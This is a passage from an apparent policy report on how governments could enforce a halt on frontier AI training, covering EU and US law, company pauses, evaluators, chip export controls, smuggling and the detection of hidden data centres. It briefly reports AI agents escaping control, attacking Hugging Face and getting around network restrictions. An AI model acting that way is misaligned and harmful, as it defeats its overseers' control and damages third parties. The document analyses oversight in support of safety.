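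It is unclear whether the Act covers models in testing. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That interpretation would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would not help much with a halt, which has to apply during training, before anything goes wrong. The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but by early December it had only asked questions.

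In July, no AI law gave an official the power to order OpenAI to stop. The EU's enforcement powers were three weeks from taking effect, and the American state laws did not include that power. Federal officials have since turned to general law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel documents and testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws could apply. These efforts may punish past conduct, but they don't make anyone responsible for monitoring future training runs.

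### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

The companies did pause some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After another agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

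These pauses are good evidence that a laboratory can stop training quickly, even when it has a lot to lose, but much weaker evidence that companies would comply with a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided which runs to stop, how long to wait and what was safe enough to resume. Nobody outside had a right to check whether the chips were idle or doing something else. The pauses were also short, and each company could expect to resume before its rivals had gained much, whereas a halt lasting years would test their compliance far more severely.

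Anthropic had already shown how easily a company can withdraw such a promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier.

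That is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, though it also suits a company that wants to keep up. If Anthropic is right, its promise could survive only under a rule that also binds its competitors. The change also exposes a weakness in laws that hold a company to its own framework. California lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A later auditor would judge the company against the weaker version and could correctly find that it complied.

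### Why laboratories are hard to police

Regulators mostly see models when companies release them, but a laboratory may use a model internally for months before release, or never release it. IFP notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the state has no inspector who could check either against the model.

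Governments also have far fewer experts than the companies they regulate. Christoph says the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to help it. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, still far fewer than the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials.

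The outsiders who could fill the gap depend on the laboratories for access and often for income. The White House accord does not specify who may audit or what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that would profit from a larger audit market, but they are right about the incentive. A company that can choose its auditor under a voluntary accord has a reason to choose a lenient one, which encourages leniency in auditors who want to be hired again.

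Even a well-staffed regulator needs a government willing to use it, and governments want the industry to succeed. Trump has made American dominance in AI a central policy aim and praises the accord as "tremendous self-policing". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, but legislators hear figures like it when they consider stricter rules. The EU faces a different pressure, since Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against two American companies to raise tensions with Washington.

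The mandatory testing that Amodei wants would ease several of these problems. He models it on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. Government testers, or private ones that the government authorises and inspects, would check models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Companies would therefore have less control over who tests their models. But the government could block only a model's release, so a company could still train the model and use it internally, for example to build the next one. Amodei accepts that governments may need harsher measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

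### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator would see much more than an annual auditor, including models that the company never releases. In September, Anthropic voluntarily committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Both companies promised access, but neither said what happens if an evaluator sees something alarming and the company disagrees.

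The Hugging Face breach suggests that access alone is not enough. OpenAI's staff took about a week to connect the attack to their agents, so an outsider with the same access might well have missed it too. METR's investigation shows what outsiders can add, but it came after the breach and took until late August. Evaluators can also cause the problem they are supposed to detect. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of agents included independent evaluators as well as AI companies.

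Under a halt, evaluators would need to notice whether thousands of chips are training a new model, which is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous or following hundreds of agents. Training takes weeks and leaves traces in the records of how computing time is allocated. A company determined to cheat could falsify those records or move the run to an undeclared site, so evaluators would still need technical checks on the chips themselves.

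Evaluators embedded in a laboratory would need an employer other than the company they watch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at American power reactors, and it can order a reactor to shut down. An evaluator invited by a laboratory has neither advantage. The laboratory can restrict what the evaluator may publish, refuse to renew the arrangement, or carry on despite an objection. To make embedded evaluators useful for enforcement, a law would have to guarantee their access, name an official for them to call, and give that official the power to stop a training run.

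### Whistleblowers

A large training run is hard to keep secret from the people who work on it. Suppose that 200 employees know about a forbidden run, and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 employees, it falls to 18%. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because colleagues share the same loyalties and often the same financial stake in the company. But the calculation shows why small changes in the willingness to report could matter a lot. Automation is a problem because a laboratory that needs fewer people to build a model also has fewer who might expose it.

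Whistleblower protection in the United States is uneven. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, recover their lawyers' fees and ask a court to stop the retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. But the law covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify. Illinois adds an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's AI Office has set up its own reporting tool.

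Congress could extend whistleblower protection to everyone at a frontier company, and IFP recommends federal legislation on this. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a state bill that would protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such laws are cheap and would be useful even without a halt. To work well during a halt, they would have to cover contractors and cloud providers' staff, and let people report directly to a regulator without first warning their managers.

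Whistleblowers would help least if the government itself were cheating. An employee who exposed a secret state project could face prosecution for revealing classified information, especially if it reached foreign inspectors. Domestic policing can catch a company that defies its government, but rivals will also worry about a company that breaks the rules with its government's approval.

### Stopping data centres instead

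Some politicians would avoid the need for inspections by restricting the data centres that laboratories depend on. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Voters approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres in November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and one new member of Congress, William Lawrence, built his campaign on opposing data centres and called for a pause on AI development. Most of the bills the firm describes would only make data centres disclose their energy and water use or pay for the power infrastructure they need.

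A construction moratorium is easy to enforce because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. It would slow the growth of computing power for every purpose, but existing data centres, which are large enough to train frontier models, would keep running. A single site with 100,000 H100s could reach even the loosest of the proposed caps, 10^27 FLOP, in about eight months. Owners could also replace old chips with faster ones unless the moratorium covered upgrades.

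A ban on new computing capacity would also restrict activities that worry few people. The same kinds of data centers train new models and run existing ones for customers, so a shortage would affect hospitals and small businesses as well as the laboratories. The laboratories would decide how to divide the capacity they had, and a company in a race might well put training first. IFP objects that a ban would prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems, and it fears that lawmakers will panic and adopt poorly designed measures like this if they have not prepared better ones. A rule against specified training runs would do less damage and stop more of the work that worries people, but enforcing it would require access to laboratories that governments mostly lack.

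The usual objection is that the work would move abroad. This is plausible for construction, since developers already rent computing power across borders and other countries would welcome the investment. If the law applied to companies as well as buildings, American courts could still enforce it against an American laboratory that rented a site overseas, because its staff, owners and bank accounts would remain within their reach. They could not enforce it against a foreign competitor that bought the chips American companies could no longer install. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to address this by adding a ban on exporting computing equipment to countries without similar laws. With the export ban, the proposal depends less on zoning and building permits than on whether the United States can control where its chips go.

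## Controlling who gets the chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to control where its best AI chips go, and above all to keep them out of China. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, not to halt AI development. But they are the only large attempt so far by either rival to restrict the other's computing power, and they have produced four years of evidence on how well a government can track chips after they leave the factory.

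### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Making and installing an AI chip involves many companies. TSMC makes the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, using ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon with light. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, completes the chip by joining the logic die to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Server makers such as Supermicro typically install eight chips in a machine, and data-centre operators connect thousands of these machines.

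Inspectors could keep records at every stage, though none of the records would be enough alone.

| Stage | What inspectors could record | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Buyer, site and servicing of each machine | What the plant makes with it |
| Logic dies | Number of working dies of each design | Orders under a false description |
| Memory | Stacks sold to each packaging plant | Stacks that buyers hoarded earlier |
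| Packaging | A serial number for each finished chip | Plants outside the agreement |
| Servers | Which chips went into which machine, and who bought it | Resale through front companies |
| Data centres | Location, owner and customers | Chips that move between visits |

Packaging is probably the best place to start a register of chips, because a chip becomes a finished product there and few plants can do the work. Inspectors could then check the register against memory sales. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. If the memory makers had sold five million stacks for H100s and the packagers had registered only 900,000 chips, inspectors would need to account for 500,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would be scrap, but a large gap would be hard to explain.

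American export law already covers several of these stages. It applies to many foreign goods that rely on American technology, so it can bind plants in Taiwan and South Korea. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added checks for plants that make and package advanced chips.

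BIS tightened those checks in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that plants now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised. This makes it harder for a front company to order AI chips under a false description, but it also hurts firms in friendly countries. Israeli chip designers, for example, cannot qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

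The November rule also creates something close to a chip register. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sales to American-owned customers there are exempt if BIS receives a monthly report listing each sale's product, quantity, computing power, destination and parties. An international register would need much the same information about every buyer, and China would need access to it.

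### Licensed sales to China

American policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government banned exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision within months, and in December Trump also allowed sales of the much more capable H200. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China and Macau could receive at most half as many chips as American customers, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

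By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. But Beijing then withheld import approval. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

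An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at half that speed the chips in Hong Kong could reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed training caps, in about 39 days. A policy that allows sales on this scale can keep China a generation or two behind on hardware, but it does not prevent large training runs.

Congress may now tighten the policy again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Companies can adapt to rules that change every year, but a halt that might last decades would need much steadier ones.

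### Smuggling

Chinese buyers who can't get chips legally will pay a lot for them. In October, a seller in mainland China offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), around three times the price a year earlier, according to a source cited by CNA. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that the controls make chips scarce, though Beijing's own import limits must explain part of the H200's price rise.

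Prosecutors describe smuggling routes through third countries and apparently legitimate sellers. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026 it charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, values those servers at $2.5 billion. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy some 80,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and these servers may have held newer chips.

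These are allegations, and they include only what investigators noticed. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Rounds wants BIS to pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, so a $100 million fine would earn someone at least $10 million. The Senate passed his bill in May and sent it to the House. The idea looks promising because a smuggling deal needs brokers, shippers and warehouse staff, few of whom are loyal to the buyer.

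Smuggling on a scale that hardly matters to trade policy could still defeat a halt. Export controls work if China's total computing power stays well below America's. But if a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP, a single group with a thousand smuggled H100s could exceed the cap within a month. The record so far suggests that an agency that relies on paperwork and prosecutions will miss shipments of that size.

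### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the risk of smuggling by renting chips abroad, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in Southeast Asia. The trade was already large by January 2025, when the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. He said the three gigawatts roughly matched Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

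The November rule is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. An operator must ask BIS before it starts serving such customers, and operators already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't explain who owns its customers, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping.

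BIS may not have the legal power to restrict remote access to chips. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also lobbied for a law that would give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this implies BIS thought it needed one. The AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access, might settle the question before a court does.

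Even if the rule survives, its limit is too high for a strict halt. A company that rented 750 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month without anyone needing a licence. A lower limit would cover such runs, but data centres would also have to investigate far more ordinary customers.

### Proving where a chip is

Most of these controls depend on what buyers say about themselves. Location verification would let a supplier or regulator check a chip's location directly. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres. The chip must then be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres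 away. A cheat can only make the chip seem further away, by delaying the reply.

Location verification can't easily tell a chip in Hong Kong from one across the border in Shenzhen. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also respond from another machine. A chip that is offline can't respond at all, so a missing response would have to trigger an inspection. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

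The industry long treated chip tracking as doubtful. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although nobody has yet shown that it works against an owner who is trying to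 defeat it.

The Chip Security Act, the second of the three bills, would require some way to detect whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March, in a version that did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose on-site audits instead, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, although inspectors need to come at random or at very short notice so that owners can't move chips before a visit. She says she has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a regulator could comply with that text by accepting an annual stock count. The version that congressional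 leaders agreed on in December still lets the department choose between tracking and monitoring inventories.

The act would apply only to chips exported from then on. Millions of older chips would stay outside the system, and someone would have to find them by other means.

### How long China will need foreign chips

Controlling chips gives the United States leverage only while China can't make enough for itself. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage could halve even if Huawei's output stayed level, because Nvidia's could double. The comparison omits China's other chip makers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

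Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has a reason to choose a low estimate. But Chinese behaviour suggests the estimate is broadly right. According to a July report in The Information, summarised by CNA, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, though the officials wanted them to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. Beijing presumably makes this exception because domestic chips are not yet good enough, or numerous enough, for training.

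China's main obstacles are chipmaking tools and memory. It has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography and relies on the older deep ultraviolet technology, which needs more steps to print the same features. It also struggles to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Chinese firms can still buy many of the older machines, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The Match Act, the third bill, would restrict more of these tools. The version introduced in April would also have covered whole companies and their affiliates, to stop firms from buying a machine for an old plant and moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

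Servicing may matter as much as new sales, because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. An earlier draft of the Match Act would have banned ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines in China. The December version only makes the company ask for permission, according to Eastland. The bill also has American officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on the allies' companies. This is sensible because restricting access to the machines depends on Dutch and Japanese firms.

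China already makes enough chips to break a halt, even though its output seems too small to win a race. Suppose Nvidia produced the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year. Huawei's output, at 4% of that, would be equivalent to 400,000 H100s, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months running at half of peak speed. Even if the United States stopped every smuggled and rented chip, it could not enforce a training cap on China by cutting off its supply. China would have to agree to the cap and let others inspect its factories.

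### Whether denial helps or hurts

Supporters think export controls give America more time and bargaining power. Anthropic argues that tighter rules could secure America a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities by 2028, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. It also fears that a close race would press companies and governments on both sides to skip safety measures. Amodei would have American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows, so better export controls would allow a longer slowdown.

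The claim that the controls have worked is hard to test. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to smuggling, rented chips and distillation of American models. By that reasoning, the controls could be called successful whether Chinese laboratories lagged or kept up. Better evidence comes from Chinese executives, who complain about the shortage of chips and blame export controls for it. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese laboratories somewhat, but the lag of about half a year is far shorter than Anthropic hopes for.

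The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that US export controls on chips have done more harm than good. In its account, people worried about AI safety first proposed limits on compute to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and officials in Washington then turned the idea into a way to hold back China. The essay says the controls cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoke Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and make war over Taiwan more likely if Beijing comes to believe that chips made there are about to give America a decisive advantage. It also claims that the controls rule out an international safety regime, because no such regime can work without China.

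That last claim is too strong, because the two governments agreed in 2026 to set up their hotline for AI incidents while the controls were in force. But the critics are right that China now treats American rules on chips as hostile. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures to the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese officials also reportedly worry that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips pass through American territory on the way to China. They would be equally suspicious of an American proposal to put tracking software on every chip.

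The two sides also disagree about whether the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. As Anthropic points out, Beijing began heavily subsidizing chips years before 2022. But an industry also needs customers, and the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have ignored. Beijing's refusal of 600,000 H200s suggests that it will now accept a shortage to keep those customers for Chinese chipmakers. If so, Washington loses leverage each time it uses the controls, and an offer of more chips will be worth less in a negotiation than many Americans assume.

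### Tracking that both sides accept

A joint register would use many of the same tools as a policy of denial, but for a different purpose. In a policy of denial, the American government decides who may buy chips, keeps the data and wants China to have fewer chips. An agreement would let both countries go on buying and making chips, but each would declare every new one and both would see the same records. The same limits on training would apply to American and Chinese laboratories.

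A register could include chips from Chinese factories, which the United States can't count through its export law. It would also reduce smuggling. Today a Chinese company may pay a smuggler simply because it wants to train an ordinary model and has no other way to get chips. If it could buy registered chips at the normal price, it would have little reason to pay three times as much unless it wanted to hide the chips. Any smuggling that remained would therefore be a much better sign of cheating.

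China would have to trust the equipment, and the United States would have to trust China's declarations. Engineers from both countries would need to examine the design, and each government would want its own servers to receive the location signals. Software that sends data to Nvidia for American audits would therefore not be enough. Both governments would also have to give up some secrecy about military data centres.

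The United States would be taking a larger risk. If it sold China more chips in return for joining the agreement, China would keep them even if the agreement later collapsed. This is a good reason to build and test the register before relaxing the controls, and to sell at first only to sites that inspectors can enter. It is a weaker reason to keep the controls permanently, because China's own production will eventually make them less effective.

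### Countries outside the agreement

Other states would host many of the data centres, and some would refuse to join. Suppliers could be allowed to provide chips only to countries that accept declarations and inspections, with America's November rule as a possible model. Suppliers would have to know who a data centre's customers are, and operators would need permission before changing what they do with the chips. But the November rule is triggered by Chinese customers, whereas a halt would need a rule triggered by anyone, of any nationality, using the chips for forbidden training.

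Host countries seem willing to give up some secrecy. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. He spoke days before BIS put Malaysia on its list of risky destinations. The Commerce Department has also warned that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or add organisations to its trade blacklist.

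Such pressure works much better if China joins in. As long as the United States and China compete, a country refused by one can turn to the other. Anthropic describes a future in which Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the poorer parts of the world. China can't supply many chips now, but it may be able to in a few years. If both powers agreed on the conditions, a holdout would have nowhere to buy chips in large numbers. It could also fairly complain that the two countries with the most computing power were deciding how much everyone else could have.

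Cutting off supplies does not affect chips a country already owns. Those chips would keep working for years, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in just over two days.

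## Finding computing capacity that nobody has declared

A government that joined a halt would declare its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then have to check whether the declaration was complete by looking for data centres it left out.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a halt into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop declared sites from breaking the rules, get every newly made chip into a declared site, and find existing chips that somebody has hidden. All three tasks follow from the principle that inspectors must control the chips wherever there are enough of them to break the agreement.

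The search for hidden chips is expected to fail first, because smaller sites start to matter as the limits on computing capacity are lowered. Inspectors can't monitor chips or cut the power at a site they haven't found, and the smaller the site, the more it resembles an ordinary building. At declared sites, lower limits mainly add cost, because inspectors can monitor each chip separately and cut the power if they can't tell what it is doing. New chips come from so few plants that inspectors can track each one from the factory, or halt production if they lose track. A secret chip plant might become possible one day, but it would be larger than the hidden data centres that inspectors would already be struggling to find.

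This ranking is convincing, but it covers only what is technically possible. It depends on states letting inspectors into their data centres and factories, and on new chips not being smuggled, although smugglers have reportedly got large numbers past the export controls. If new chips were tracked reliably, the search for hidden ones would get easier every year as the hidden stock wore out, but if smugglers could keep replacing that stock, the search would have to continue indefinitely.

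Some proposals include few or no measures for detecting hidden sites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues have none, and the one by Miotti and colleagues relies on satellites, aircraft and electricity data. The omission matters less for Aguirre's proposal than for Al Ramiah and colleagues', because it takes a huge site to exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, and the other cap is a hundred times lower.

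### How many chips are unaccounted for

The best public evidence includes Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which catalogues the largest AI sites using satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. One entry, *Google Omaha*, covers a Nebraska site with the computing power of about 199,000 H100s.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch AI catalogued hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined search would find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Ownership is easier to establish than location, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But an inspector who knows that Google owns a chip still doesn't know which building it is in.

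That leaves about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million. Most of that million are probably in ordinary businesses that never published their purchases, but the totals alone can't rule out that somebody has gathered them in one place. If they matched the H100, together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days at half of peak speed.

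The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to the rest. The blog's writer also wrote parts of the plan, so this is not an independent assessment. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

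In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional Research for Plan A*, the forecasters also consider a scenario in which China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. They estimate that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They remain substantially uncertain, and members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

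A million chips would be about 5% of the world's stock, more than three times the share that Plan A leaves untraced. Much of the difference probably arises because Epoch AI used public information, whereas Plan A assumes that governments can read the chip makers' sales records and want the agreement to work.

But even 1.5% of today's stock is about 300,000 chips, enough to pass the loosest proposed cap in under three months. This is tolerable under Plan A because AI development continues at monitored sites, and the open projects there would stay well ahead of a hidden one. The forecasters think that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off rapid self-improvement. Under a halt, the open projects would stop advancing, so a hidden project could overtake them however slowly it moved, and a halt meant to last for decades would give it enough time to reach rapid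 self-improvement.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what this equipment would look like at three sizes.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

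A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, cooled by the kind of packaged unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

A test on satellite images fits this account. Joshua Clymer built a program to decide whether an image shows a data centre. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and none drew between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could lie anywhere in that range.

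Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms, which would matter in a nationwide search. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, searching a million would produce a thousand false leads. Looking for smaller data centres would produce more, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch hotels.

Even data centres larger than 10 MW can be hard to find from public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Satellite images can confirm a site only if somebody thinks to look there or a program searches everywhere.

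Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre runs day and night and its load is nearly flat, while most businesses use much less at night. At 10 MW, an undeclared site could still be confused with a smelter, paper mill, chip factory, cryptocurrency mine or another data centre. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, though this is probably too low because it misses many Chinese and private sites. The number above 1 MW is somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000, and cold stores and large hospitals have similar loads. At 0.1 MW, a site could hide among millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

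Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they treat as independent. Suppose each method wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. Out of a million such buildings, either method alone would flag 10,000, but if the errors were independent, only 100 would be flagged by both. The real improvement would be smaller, because hospitals and cold stores have both large chillers, which show up in satellite images, and steady electricity use, so both methods would flag some of the same buildings.

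The smallest computing capacity that inspectors can detect will also grow as chips do more arithmetic per watt, because satellites detect heat while a training cap limits arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to go from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At the later rate, a site drawing 10 MW for its computers could hold more than 20,000 H100-equivalents.

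### What a hidden site could do

A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed take about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and the other times in the table scale proportionally.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 234 days | 6.4 years | 640 years |
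| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's | 23 days | 234 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers beside a small building | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
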